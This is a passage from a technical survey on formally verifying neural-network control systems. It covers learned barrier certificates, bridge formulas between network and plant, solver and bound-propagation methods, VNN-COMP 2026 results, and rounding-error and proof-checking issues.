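The main argument for networks is that they can represent more shapes, but these experiments provide limited evidence that the extra shapes matter. Seven of the eight certificates from Peruffo and colleagues are polynomials, because they chose polynomial activation functions to make checking easier. In their study and the set-based one, every certificate for a system with four or more variables is a flat boundary. An SVM without a kernel can also represent a flat boundary, so the results with eight or nine variables are little evidence of how well curved neural certificates scale.

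Direct comparisons between SVMs and neural certificates are hard to find, but one can work out the SVM's boundary by hand for some benchmarks. In the three-variable Ratschan system, ẋ₂ = x₃ and ẋ₃ = −10 sin x₂ − x₂. Both x₂ and x₃ range from −0.2 to 0.3 in the initial set and from −0.3 to −0.25 in the unsafe set, while the ranges of x₁ overlap. An SVM trained on the corners of the two boxes would choose the widest-margin plane, x₂ + x₃ = −0.45. On the part of this plane inside the state space, B decreases at a rate of at least 1.3, so the plane is already a valid certificate. The same is true of the versions with five, seven and nine variables.

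The four-variable Peruffo system gives the opposite result. Each variable is the derivative of the one before it, and

ẋ₄ = −576x₁ − 2400x₂ − 4180x₃ − 3980x₄.

The widest-margin plane is x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ = −1.8. At the point (−2, −0.8, 0, 1) on this plane, the system moves towards the unsafe side, so the plane is not a certificate. Training with the third penalty finds another plane that is a certificate. The boundary has the same shape as an SVM's, so the useful addition in this example is the penalty on motion.

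The SVM's main advantage is that its training problem is convex and has one best boundary, whereas network training can proceed differently on each run. In the joint-training study, five runs on the academic example took between 4 and 42 minutes. Network training also has no term that reliably widens the margin. The tolerances ε₁ and ε₂ are a weak substitute, because multiplying B by a large number can satisfy them without moving the boundary.

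But training an SVM would also stop being a convex problem if the SVM had to satisfy the third condition. With a fixed polynomial kernel, B and its rate of change are both linear in the weights, but the condition applies only where B is zero, and the weights determine where that is. The 2018 method kept the problem convex only by requiring B to decrease everywhere.

A neural certificate also complicates the proof when the controller is a network, because the third condition then involves both networks. On the car problem, Tuncali and colleagues used a quadratic certificate to verify controllers with up to 1,000 neurons, while the jointly trained controller had five. The two studies had different aims and used different solvers, so the certificate may not explain the whole difference.

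Abate (2025) argues for neural certificates in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*. The learner can be imprecise because a precise checker tests its output, and networks can represent flexible shapes and be trained with methods that scale well. On this view, it does not matter that training has no unique answer.

Supporters add that convex methods also have reliability problems. Sum-of-squares programs compute with rounded numbers, and *Safe Reach Set Computation via Neural Barrier Certificates* (2024) describes their results as potentially unsound for that reason. The polynomials that Z3 could not confirm in 2020 support this criticism. Polynomials remain competitive on small polynomial systems, where PRoTECT had six successes and was sometimes the fastest tool. But neither sum-of-squares tool solved Exponential, whose equations are not polynomial, and most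 loops with neural controllers are not polynomial either. The case for neural certificates is therefore stronger for non-polynomial systems, provided the checker can handle them.

Abate says that these methods urgently need to scale better. He describes one approach that drops the SMT solver and uses the training samples to compute a statistical guarantee for the certificate. This avoids the slowest step but leaves some probability of an unsafe run, as do the guarantees that Karg and Lucia computed for their SVMs.

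## Splitting the proof between the network and the plant, from 2021

Because SMT solvers scaled poorly to large networks and network verifiers could not handle most plants, researchers looked for ways to split the proof of consecution between the two kinds of tool.

### Learned policies with almost no plant

Some controllers control a plant simple enough for a network verifier to handle. One example is Aurora, a neural network that controls how fast a computer sends data over the internet. Its inputs are three measurements for each of its last ten outputs: the change in delay, the delay relative to the lowest so far, and the ratio of data sent to data received. A positive output raises the sending rate and a negative one lowers it.

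The state is the list of the last ten sets of measurements. At each step the oldest set drops out and a new one arrives. The proof allows the new measurements to take any values within a stated range, instead of modeling how the internet produces them. The plant model then only requires that two consecutive inputs share nine sets of measurements, which can be written as equations that a network verifier can accept.

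*Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) uses this structure in the tool whiRL 2.0. The previous version relied on bounded model checking, and the new one adds k-induction, which can also prove properties of infinite runs. For a safety property, the verifier looks for k consecutive states, starting from any state, of which only the last is bad. If there are none, and no run of fewer than k states from an initial state ends in a bad state, the system is safe. With k = 2, this is the usual check of initiation and consecution.

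A larger k can prove some properties that fail consecution, but not all. In the first section's loop, which adds y to x and then 1 to y, no k can prove x ≥ 0. The run from (2,−2) through (0,−1) to (−1,0) satisfies x ≥ 0 for two states before violating it, and starting with a more negative y and a suitable x can make the violation come after any number of states.

The same method can prove that something good eventually happens. The verifier looks for k consecutive states with no good state among them. If there are none, every sequence of k consecutive states must include a good one.

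| System | Property proved | k | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | If conditions stay excellent, it eventually raises the sending rate | 2 | seconds |
| Aurora | If conditions stay poor, it eventually lowers the sending rate | 5 | about 4.5 hours |
| Pensieve, which chooses video quality | After slow downloads, the highest resolution is not its first choice | 1 | about 20 minutes |
| DeepRM, which schedules computing jobs | If all queued jobs are identical, it prefers starting job 2 to waiting | not used | seconds |

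The previous version could not prove the first three properties. The Pensieve result covers only cases where the last eight downloads all took the same time, from 4 to 15 seconds in steps of 0.1. The DeepRM result proves a defect in the scheduler, which prefers job 2 to waiting even when no processor or memory is free.

The verifier needs a copy of the network for each of the k states, which limits the method. Aurora has only 48 hidden neurons, so the 4.5-hour proof involved just 240 neurons across all the copies.

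whiRL 2.0 also has a semi-automated search for what Amir and colleagues call invariants. Aurora should never lower its rate when conditions are excellent, but earlier work had found cases where it does. The tool therefore looks for a limit on the size of the reduction. It keeps one value that the verifier has proved impossible and one that can occur, and repeatedly tests the midpoint between them. A similar search finds how much data must go missing before Aurora always slows down. For this second question, copies of Aurora that had earned similar rewards in training gave different kinds of answer. Some depended on the ratio between the highest and lowest recent measurements, others on their absolute values.

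Each of these bounds describes a single evaluation of the network, so it is not an inductive invariant. Proving consecution requires connecting the bound to the plant's next state.

### A bridge between the network and the plant

Zhou and Tripakis make this connection with an intermediate formula, which they call a bridge. Let P be the candidate, s the state, a the network's action and s′ the next state. The bridge has to satisfy two conditions:

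- if s is in P and a is the network's output for s, then the bridge holds for s and a;
- if the bridge holds for s and a, and the plant can move from s to s′ under a, then s′ is in P.

Together these imply consecution. The first condition does not involve the plant, and the second does not involve the network.

Take the one-dimensional loop from 2018 and 2019, with plant x′ = x + u, network output u = 1.2 − 0.5x and candidate x ≤ 2.525. A suitable bridge is

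x ≤ 2.525 and u ≤ 1.25 − 0.5x.

The network satisfies the second inequality by a margin of 0.05. For the plant, x + u ≤ 0.5x + 1.25, which is at most 2.5125 when x ≤ 2.525, so the next state is in the candidate. This argument uses no fact about the network other than the inequality for u. The network with a spike fails the first condition because at x = 2.11 it outputs 1.145, which exceeds the bound of 0.195.

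A bridge that mentions only the action is often too weak. If the candidate is 0 ≤ x ≤ 2.525, the network's output ranges from −0.0625 to 1.2. This range alone does not exclude x = 2.525 with u = 1.2, which leads to 3.725. The network never outputs 1.2 at x = 2.525, but ruling out this combination requires a formula that relates the action to the state.

Some bridge always exists if the candidate satisfies consecution, since one can use "s is in P and a is the network's output for s" itself. But then the second condition is the original problem again. The algorithm of Zhou and Tripakis builds a simpler bridge from pieces of the candidate:

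1. Start with the whole candidate as a single piece.
2. Take a piece and compute a guaranteed range for the network's outputs on it, using bound propagation.
3. Ask the SMT solver Z3 whether every state in the piece, with every action in the range, leads back into the candidate. If so, add "the state is in this piece and the action is in this range" to the bridge, joined with "or".
4. If not, ask whether they all lead outside. If so, the candidate fails consecution and the algorithm stops.
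5. Otherwise, halve the piece along every dimension and put the new pieces back on the list.

When the list is empty, the bridge is complete. It satisfies the first condition by construction.

For the loop with candidate 0 ≤ x ≤ 2.525, the algorithm needs five cuts, assuming exact ranges. The first cut is at x = 1.2625. The lower half passes because u is at most 1.2 there, so the next state is at most 2.4625. The upper half fails because the largest output there is 0.569, and adding it to 2.525 gives about 3.09, which is over the limit. The algorithm keeps cutting the uppermost piece until all six pieces pass. The slanted inequality u ≤ 1.25 − 0.5x would work for the whole interval without any cuts, but the algorithm records only a fixed range of actions for each piece.

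The algorithm may also run forever. The set 0 ≤ x ≤ 2.4 satisfies consecution, but the loop maps the state 2.4 to itself. The largest output on the uppermost piece occurs at the piece's lower end, and adding that output to 2.4 gives more than 2.4. The piece therefore never passes, however short it is.

### Results on a two-dimensional maze

Zhou and Tripakis tested the method on an object that a network steers through a plane. The plant is x′ = x + 0.1a and y′ = y + 0.1b, where a and b are the network's outputs. In a second version, noise multiplies both movements by an unknown number between 0.5 and 1. Every test used the same candidate, a rectangle chosen by hand. The table gives the times in seconds for some of the networks, all with two layers. "Single formula" means giving Z3 the network and the plant together.

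| Neurons per layer | Single formula | Single formula, noise | Bridge | Bridge, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 51.6 | 39.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 48 | 410.1 | 3,002.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 56 | 1,203.8 | over an hour | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 128 | over an hour | over an hour | 2.2 (refuted) | 1.4 |
| 512 | over an hour | over an hour | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| 1,024 | over an hour | over an hour | 1.9 | 5.2 |

The method proved consecution in every case except the noise-free network with 128 neurons per layer. For that network, it showed that the rectangle is not an invariant, though another candidate might be.

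Zhou and Tripakis also tried to give the whole problem to network verifiers. These accepted constraints on a network's inputs and on its outputs, but not equations such as x′ = x + 0.1a, which combine the two. Noise was another obstacle because a network has only one output for each input.

Tools that compute the reachable states step by step were also fast, but covered only 50 steps. NNV and JuliaReach each failed to confirm safety for two of the noise-free networks, because they overestimate the set of reachable states.

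The splitting makes large networks manageable, but the maze has only two state variables. Each cut produces four pieces with two state variables and 64 with six, so the method's speed on the maze is weak evidence of its speed on plants with more state variables.

### The bridge is an interpolant

A bridge is exactly a Craig interpolant, as defined in the first section, for two formulas A and B, although Zhou and Tripakis do not describe it as one. Let A be "s is in P and a is the network's output for s", and let B be "the plant can move from s to s′ under a, and s′ is not in P". The first bridge condition requires that A imply the bridge, and the second that the bridge contradict B. The bridge's only variables are s and a, which A and B share.

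In the loop, A is the strongest interpolant and x + u ≤ 2.525 is the weakest. The bridge above lies between them. It needs both of its inequalities, because u ≤ 1.25 − 0.5x alone also allows x = 10 with u = −3.75, where x + u is 6.25.

A bridge is also an interpolant, but where McMillan used interpolants as guesses at the invariant, a bridge is part of the proof that a given guess is correct. It describes pairs of states and actions rather than states alone.

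Of the older ways to find interpolants, learning from samples carries over better than extraction from a proof. Extraction would first require a proof that A and B conflict, which is the single-formula problem that took Z3 more than an hour. To learn a bridge without that proof, one could run the network on states in the candidate to get good pairs (s, a), use the plant's equations to find bad pairs, and train an SVM to separate them. A network verifier would then check the result against A, and an SMT solver would check it against B. For plants with linear equations, the SVM's slanted boundary might replace many rectangular pieces. None of the studies in this section tests this approach.

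### Proving the plant's half once

*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar split for more complicated plants. A person writes a condition on the network and proves, in an interactive theorem prover, that the system is safe with any controller that satisfies it. A network verifier then checks whether the actual network satisfies the condition. After retraining, only this check needs repeating.

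In one example, a car has to stay on a straight road in a crosswind. In each unit of time the wind changes by at most 1, and the position sensor is never off by more than 0.25. The network reads the current sensor value r and the previous one q, and its output N is added to the car's sideways velocity. The condition is

|N + 2r − q| < 1.25 whenever r and q are between −3.25 and 3.25.

The network's action therefore has to stay close to q − 2r, a simple rule based on the sensor values. Under that rule, the car's old position and velocity cancel out of its next position, leaving only the latest change in the wind (at most 1), the sensor errors (at most 0.75 in total) and the network's deviation from the rule (less than 1.25). The car is therefore always less than 3 units from the centre of the road, so its next sensor value is in the range that the condition covers.

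The other example is a device that doses an antibiotic, where the drug level changes continuously between doses. The network must meet one condition: the current level plus the peak of the new dose must not exceed the safe limit. If it does, and each dose peaks before the next is given, the level never exceeds the limit. The proof takes about 1,200 lines in the theorem prover Rocq, and the verifier Marabou confirmed that a network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons meets the condition. The proof rules out only overdoses, so a network that always chose a dose of zero would also pass.

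*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* had already divided the proof in this way, but Daggitt and colleagues note that a person still had to join the two halves on paper. Their software, Vehicle, translates the same condition for both the verifier and the theorem prover. The theorem prover accepts the verifier's answer without checking it, and someone still has to find the condition by hand.

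### Computing the invariant set

In these studies, a person supplies the candidate or the condition. *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (Song, Wang and Yang, 2026) computes an invariant set for a controller that is already trained. Its network verifier, α,β-CROWN, accepts only boxes as input regions, but the invariant sets of non-linear systems are rarely boxes. Song and colleagues therefore train a second network, T, which maps each state to a point in another space of the same dimension and has an exact inverse. The candidate is a fixed cube in that space. Training adjusts T until simulated runs that start in the cube stay there for three steps. The verifier then checks whether a full step from any point in the cube (back through the inverse of T, through the controller and plant, and forward through T) ends in the cube.

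In the original space, the candidate is the set of states x where every coordinate of T(x) is between −1 and 1, so T defines the boundary as a classifier would. The check puts the network and the plant back into one formula, which is possible now that α,β-CROWN accepts operations such as sines and products.

The method found invariant sets for all 45 controllers tested: 20 for a pendulum (two state variables), 20 for a pole on a cart (four) and five for a simplified aircraft (six). The networks were small, with 24 neurons for the aircraft and 128 for the other two systems. An existing method found none, but it normally trains the controller as well, which it could not do in this test.

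Song and colleagues compared each set's volume with that of a box chosen by experts. For the pendulum, the median set volume was 1.31 and the box's was 1.80. For the aircraft, they were 0.012 and 51.2. In most single variables, the aircraft sets were at least half as wide as the box, so they must be very thin in directions that combine several variables, and few starting states would lie inside one. The search also does not use an unsafe set, so a user has to check initiation and sufficiency afterwards. The proofs cover only the states at each time step, so motion between steps needs a separate error bound.

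In *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems*, Ye, Zhang and Xu (2026) look for the largest control invariant set of a plant whose own model contains a network. Karg and Lucia's stronger method requires a set of this kind.

The algorithm starts with all permitted states and divides them into boxes. For each box, it looks for one input that sends the whole box back into the set. It bounds the known equations and the network separately, then adds the bounds. The resulting bounds on the next state are linear in the input, so whether an input works can change only where a bound crosses the edge of a box. These crossings divide the possible inputs into finitely many regions, and the algorithm needs to test only one input from each. It halves boxes that fail, discards them once they are too small, and repeats until the set stops changing. A companion algorithm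 finds states from which a violation is unavoidable, so only states in neither set remain undecided.

Ye and colleagues test their method on two problems, each with two state variables. The lane-keeping problem, which uses a tiny network, took less than four seconds. The other problem uses a network with three layers of 256 neurons to model an object moving through a turbulent flow. Making the smallest boxes four times narrower raised the time for this problem from 80 seconds to 34 minutes. In both problems, the network approximates known equations, and the guarantee applies to the network rather than to the equations. The method chooses the control inputs itself, so it does not verify a neural controller.

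### Interpolants that explain a network

Researchers have also extracted Craig interpolants directly from proofs about networks, to explain why a network classifies an input as it does. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues, 2025) starts from a single case, such as a patient whom a network rates as at high risk of a heart attack. Formula A fixes every input to that patient's values. Formula B describes the network and requires a different classification. An SMT solver proves that the two formulas conflict. The interpolant extracted from this proof is a formula over the inputs alone, and the network gives the same rating to every patient who satisfies it. The interpolant can relate inputs to each other, such as age and cholesterol, whereas earlier explanations give a separate range for each input.

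For a heart-attack network with 50 hidden neurons, computing an interpolant took about 0.04 seconds, and the result had about 51 inequalities. Simplifying the formulas as far as possible reduced one version to about four inequalities but took 17 seconds. For a network with 200 hidden neurons that reads handwritten digits, computing an interpolant took about ten seconds, and the formulas had from 209 to more than 67,000 inequalities, depending on the interpolation algorithm. The time also rose steeply with the number of layers.

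These interpolants could supply part of a bridge. If a controller chooses from a short list of actions, each interpolant describes a region of states where the controller always chooses the same action. Such regions can have slanted sides, whereas Zhou and Tripakis use boxes. But Labbaf and colleagues study single classifications, without a plant or a next state, so their formulas don't show whether the chosen action keeps the system safe. Their proofs are also fast partly because A fixes every input to a number. A candidate invariant lets the inputs vary over a whole region, so the solver must consider many more combinations of active and inactive neurons.

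## How the learned parts are checked, and how far the check can be trusted

A learned invariant is only as reliable as the checker that accepted it. To check conditions that contain neural networks, researchers first used general SMT solvers, then mixed-integer optimisation, and later programs that compute guaranteed bounds on a network's output.

The one-dimensional loop can test each of them. Its plant is x′ = x + u, its network computes u = ReLU(1.2 − 0.5x) − ReLU(0.5x − 1.2), and the candidate invariant is x ≤ 2.525. Most checkers need a bounded region, so let the candidate be 0 ≤ x ≤ 2.525. The next state is never negative, so consecution fails only if a state in this range has x′ > 2.525.

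### A solver with a numerical tolerance

No solver can decide every formula with functions such as sine and tanh, so the SMT solver dReal, which Tuncali and colleagues used in 2018, is exact in only one of its two answers. The user chooses a small tolerance δ, and dReal returns one of the following:

- "unsat": the formula has no solution;
- "δ-sat": the formula has a solution if every inequality may fail by up to δ. The original formula may or may not have one.

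To find the answer, dReal divides the region into boxes and computes a range for each expression on each box, rounding outward so that the range includes every value the expression can take there. It discards boxes that cannot contain a solution and divides the rest. If no boxes remain, the answer is "unsat".

For the loop, dReal searches for a state with x′ − 2.525 > 0. The largest value of the left-hand side is −0.0625, at x = 2.525. With δ = 0.01, even the weakened query has no solution, so dReal must return "unsat", which proves consecution. With δ = 0.1, it may return "δ-sat" and a state such as x = 2.5, although the loop moves that state safely to 2.45. If the candidate were 0 ≤ x ≤ 2.4, no δ, however small, would guarantee "unsat", because the loop maps 2.4 to itself.

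This asymmetry suits counterexample-guided synthesis, because the proof relies only on the exact answer.

According to *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data*, solvers of this type also need a bounded region and have trouble proving stability near a rest point, where the certificate's rate of change approaches zero and no fixed tolerance is small enough. The study therefore uses the solver only outside a small ball around the rest point and analyses the inside with a linear approximation. A barrier certificate avoids this problem unless the rest point lies on its boundary.

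### ReLU units as yes-or-no choices

Mixed-integer optimisation encodes each ReLU unit exactly. Suppose the unit's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number m. Its output y satisfies

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ m·b and y ≤ z − l(1 − b),

where b must be 0 or 1. If b = 1, these inequalities force y = z. If b = 0, they force y = 0.

The loop becomes a set of linear constraints with two such choices, under which a solver can maximise x′. The maximum is 2.4625, which is below 2.525, so consecution holds. To avoid trying every combination, the solver usually starts by letting each b take any value from 0 to 1, which gives a linear program and an upper bound on x′. It fixes individual choices only if that bound is too high. For this loop, the first bound is already 2.4625.

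Good values for l and m also help, because they can show that a unit's input cannot change sign, and such a unit needs no choice. The verifier α,β-CROWN uses this encoding for smaller networks and takes l and m from the bounds it computes, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

The encoding works only if the plant is piecewise linear too, so a plant with a sine in its equations needs an approximation first. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) write in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* that mixed-integer methods handle only relatively shallow networks, and that both these methods and SMT solvers scale poorly because they make little use of graphics processors.

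### Bound propagation and splitting

Bound propagation computes a range that is guaranteed to contain the output but may be too wide. The simplest version passes intervals through the network. For x from 2 to 2.525, the first ReLU unit outputs at most 0.2 and the second at least 0, so u ≤ 0.2 and x′ ≤ 2.725. This bound exceeds 2.525, so the result is inconclusive. Splitting the interval at 2.3 and 2.45 gives tighter bounds.

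| Piece | Upper bound on u | Upper bound on x′ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 2.3 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| 2.3 to 2.45 | 0.05 | 2.5 |
| 2.45 to 2.525 | −0.025 | 2.5 |

All three pieces pass, which proves consecution for this part of the candidate.

The first bound was loose because it added the largest x to the largest u, although the largest u occurs at the smallest x. α,β-CROWN avoids much of this error by using linear functions of x as bounds. For x from 2 to 2.525, the first unit's output lies on or below the line from 0.2 at x = 2 to 0 at x = 2.525. The second unit's output is at least its input, 0.5x − 1.2. So x′ is at most x plus the line's value minus (0.5x − 1.2), which equals 2.4 at x = 2 and 2.4625 at x = 2.525. A linear function is largest at an end of the interval, so x′ ≤ 2.4625, without any splitting. The same calculation on the interval from 0 to 2.525 also gives 2.4625, which covers the whole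 candidate.

For a unit whose input z can have either sign, any line αz with α from 0 to 1 is a valid lower bound on the output. The calculation used α = 1 for the second unit. With α = 0, the bound on x′ would have been exactly 2.525, leaving no margin. α,β-CROWN adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent to tighten the final bound. In a deeper network, it works backwards from the output, replacing one layer at a time with linear bounds until only the input variables remain.

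Li and colleagues describe three stages:

1. Search for a counterexample by following gradients from many starting points.
2. If there is none, compute bounds once over the whole region.
3. If the bounds are inconclusive, split the region and repeat on the pieces, tens of thousands at a time on a graphics processor.

The check returns "verified", "falsified" or, if time runs out, "unknown". One splitting rule cuts the box along the variable with the largest product of its coefficient in the linear bound and the box's width along that variable.

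The first stage can miss a narrow violation, especially when the system has many state variables. In the network with a spike between 2.10 and 2.12, the spike takes up 0.8% of the candidate, so a few hundred random starts would probably hit it. With six state variables, a spike equally narrow in every direction would fill about one part in four trillion of the region, and random starts would almost certainly miss it. The third stage still could not return "verified", because no valid bound can exclude a real violation.

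α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes as input regions, so Li and colleagues rewrite a condition on a curved region as an "or" condition on a surrounding box. For example, the barrier condition on the set h ≥ 0 becomes "the rate of change of h is at least −αh, or h < 0", where α is a positive constant. A piece of the box passes if the bounds prove either part. For a neural certificate, the verifier also includes the gradient calculation in the function it bounds, so it can check the rate of change the same way.

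### What verifiers could handle in 2026

The annual competition VNN-COMP runs verifiers on hardware of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that thirteen tools took part in 2026 and that the main track had 3,373 problems. α,β-CROWN came first with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples, and gave no correct answer for the other 209 problems. The table shows how many problems the top three tools solved in six of the 24 sets.

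| Problem set | Input variables | Network parameters | Problems | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural safety certificates (cersyve) | 2 to 6 | 1,000 to 4,000 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| Stability of a quadrotor's controller (LSNC-ReLU) | 6 | 275 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 8 |
| Aircraft collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 13,000 | 186 | 186 | 186 | 186 |
| Image classifier (VGGNet16) | 150,000 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 16 | 15 |
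| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 160 | 158 | 119 |
| Traffic signs | 2,700 to 12,000 | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 45 | 36 | 22 | 1 |

The certificate problems are the closest to safety invariants. Each combines the certificate, the controller and the plant in one network, and the tool must check whether the certificate satisfies sufficiency and consecution over a whole bounded state space. The time limits averaged about a minute and a half for each certificate problem and less than half a minute for each stability problem. The original checks on ACAS Xu took from seconds to days, and some never finished, but three tools have now solved every problem in that set with a limit of 116 seconds each.

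The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. PyRAT solved most of the problems on a network with 138 million parameters but only eight of the 80 on a network with 275 parameters. The large network's problems concern small changes to one image, sometimes to a single pixel, while the small network's problems involve a certificate that has to work across a whole region of states.

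Finding a flaw in a bad certificate was also much easier than proving a good one correct. Six of the 12 certificates had counterexamples, and even SobolBox, a tool based on sampling, found one for each. Only three tools proved the other six correct. SuperSimple, which uses bound propagation without splitting, proved none of them. On the traffic signs, all 36 of α,β-CROWN's answers were counterexamples, and no tool proved any property.

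These results cover plants with at most six state variables. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) still lists scalability as a challenge for network verification.

### A fixed number of steps or unlimited time

Many tools for closed loops use reachability analysis instead of an invariant. They start from the initial set and compute, step by step, a set that contains every state the system could be in. ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for continuous and hybrid systems, has a category for loops with neural controllers (*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, 2025).

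In the one-dimensional loop, the exact set is 0 to 1 at the start, 1.2 to 1.7 after one step, and 1.8 to 2.05 after two. Simple interval bounds give 0.7 to 2.2 after one step and 0.8 to 3.05 after two. The last range includes unsafe states, so the analysis raises a false alarm. Each step after the first starts from a set that is already too large, so the errors accumulate.

ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, point out that a controller usually performs better when it acts more often, but the analysis then needs more steps to cover the same period. In earlier studies, more frequent control reduced the region where a tool could prove safety.

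An analysis of 50 steps does not prove that the system is safe at step 51. This can be enough for a task that ends, such as docking, but a cruise controller may run for hours and needs an inductive invariant, which guarantees safety for any number of steps.

Reachability analysis can also produce an invariant. Kresse and colleagues check whether the set at one step lies inside the set at the step before. If it does, the union of the sets so far is an inductive invariant. The exact sets in the example never pass this test, because they keep moving towards 2.4. But if the analysis rounds each set outward to one decimal place, the fifth set, 2.3 to 2.4, lies inside the fourth, 2.2 to 2.4. Since none of the sets contains an unsafe state, these five steps prove that the system is safe for unlimited time.

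ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues achieve something similar by dividing the state space into cells and computing which cells can lead to which. There are finitely many cells, so a search through them eventually covers every possible run. To analyse a controller that acts continuously, they replace the network near each cell with a linear model and add a bound on the error.

### Wrong answers from verifiers

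A verifier is a complicated program and can have bugs. VNN-COMP gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. In the 2026 main track, the organisers counted 955 wrong answers from Agate, 94 from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum, 14 from SuperSimple, 10 from ACT, two from SobolBox, and one each from CORA and α,β-CROWN. The other five tools had none.

These numbers combine false proofs with invalid or missing counterexamples. False proofs are more dangerous because they can certify an unsafe system, while a bad counterexample may waste a round of training. Agate's developer attributes its poor result partly to a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples.

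False proofs are harder to detect because the organisers usually don't know the right answer. They accept a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. SobolBox evaluates a network at selected points and searches near the extremes. When it finds no violation, it may answer "unsat", which its developer acknowledges is not a proof. It still received credit for 204 proofs in 2026. On 21 problems about an image generator, it received credit for nine, one more than either α,β-CROWN or Vibecheck.

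Problems with known answers provide a better test. SAT ReLU consists of networks built from Boolean formulas, 50 with a solution and 50 without. SoundnessBench contains counterexamples that its designers made hard to find. α,β-CROWN gave its only wrong answer on SoundnessBench, which the α,β-CROWN team had proposed.

A correct verifier can also prove the wrong property if it misreads the specification. The competition's older file format had no well-defined syntax, and each tool's parser accepted slightly different input. The 2026 competition introduced a version with a formal grammar and ready-made parsers.

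Vibecheck, which came second in the competition with no wrong answers, was written largely by an AI coding tool, Claude Code, over two months. Ladner and colleagues describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that people directed an AI system rather than writing the code themselves. Its competition record is good evidence that it works, but few bugs would show up in a test where most right answers are unknown.

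### Rounding errors

Most proofs treat a network as a function on real numbers, while a computer rounds the result of each operation. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. The order in which a processor adds numbers can therefore change a network's output.

This affected the 2025 competition, where some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another. Kaulen and colleagues calculated the results twice, once with an exact test for counterexamples and once with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. With the tolerance, wrong answers rose from 55 to 437 for SobolBox, 2 to 20 for CORA, 0 to 19 for NNV, 5 to 17 for NeuralSAT and 0 to 2 for PyRAT. Each increase equals the drop in the number of proofs credited to that tool.

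Many of those proofs may have been correct, because a property loosened by 10⁻⁶ can have a counterexample even if the original has none. In 2026, the organisers therefore required every counterexample to satisfy the input conditions exactly. A tool still gets points for a counterexample whose output misses the required range by at most 10⁻⁴, but that counterexample cannot overturn another tool's proof.

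A proof can allow for rounding by leaving a margin. The split proof of the loop shows that x′ ≤ 2.5, so consecution still holds if rounding changes the next state by less than 0.025. The linear bound allows an error of up to 0.0625. Someone still has to show that the rounding error is smaller than the margin, and to account for rounding in the verifier's own calculations. PyRAT's developers state that the tool does the latter when it runs on an ordinary processor.

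In 2018, Tuncali and colleagues assumed that the deployed network matches the formula given to dReal. No network that runs in floating-point arithmetic matches it exactly, and their study did not bound the difference. Kresse and colleagues use controllers that avoid most of this problem. Each controller is a Boolean circuit made mainly of small lookup tables and needs no floating-point multiplication, so the verifier can analyse the same circuit that runs on the chip.

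### Proofs that a small program can check

A counterexample is easy to check by running the network. To make a proof equally easy to check, the verifier has to record the steps. For ReLU networks, it can record the weighted sums from Farkas's lemma, because all the constraints are linear once each unit is fixed as active or inactive.

The loop has two units and so four cases:

- If exactly one unit is active, x′ = 0.5x + 1.2. A violation means 0.5x − 1.325 > 0, and the candidate requires 2.525 − x ≥ 0. The first inequality plus half the second gives −0.0625 > 0.
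- If neither is active, x′ = x. A violation means x − 2.525 > 0, and adding 2.525 − x ≥ 0 gives 0 > 0.
- If both are active, x′ = 2.4, so a violation means −0.125 > 0.

The first item covers two of the cases. A small program can confirm these sums with exact fractions, regardless of how the verifier found them. A bug in the verifier could then prevent a proof but could not make a false one pass.

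For a larger network, the record has to cover every case or box that the verifier considered separately, so a long search produces a long proof. VNN-COMP does not yet require such proofs. Ladner and colleagues describe them as a longer-term goal and cite research from 2022 onwards on producing them. Such proofs would also allow Daggitt and colleagues' theorem prover to check the network verifier's answer, which it currently accepts without checking.

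### The equations and the plant

Even a correctly checked proof covers only the model given to the checker. In the competition's quadrotor problems, the plant is itself a small network, trained to approximate the aircraft's equations. A proof about that network would apply to the equations only with a bound on the approximation error, and to a real quadrotor only with further evidence.

Cameras widen the gap, because no equation describes every image a camera might take. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues study an aircraft that steers along a taxiway using images from a wing-mounted camera. As in earlier work on the same aircraft, they replace the camera with a network that generates images. Its inputs are the aircraft's position, its heading, and two numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 that represent changes in the surroundings. Its images are grey and only 8 by 16 pixels. The proof covers only images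 that this network can generate, so the guarantee does not cover a shadow or wet patch that the network cannot reproduce.

When nobody knows the plant's equations, engineers can estimate them from measurements. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* does this by assuming that the equations combine functions from a known list. If the measurements are exact and varied enough, linear algebra gives the coefficients. For inexact measurements, the paper derives conditions that guarantee stability for every model consistent with the data. Instead of trusting one estimated model, an engineer relies on two assumptions that can be examined: that the list is complete and that the errors stay within the stated bound.

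### After a failed check

The next step depends on the result of the check. If the result is "unknown", one can allow more time, split the region being checked more finely, or train a certificate with a larger margin. If the check finds a counterexample to a certificate, one can add it to the training data. But if the controller itself is unsafe, no certificate will pass, and the controller has to change. Retraining it can introduce new failures elsewhere.

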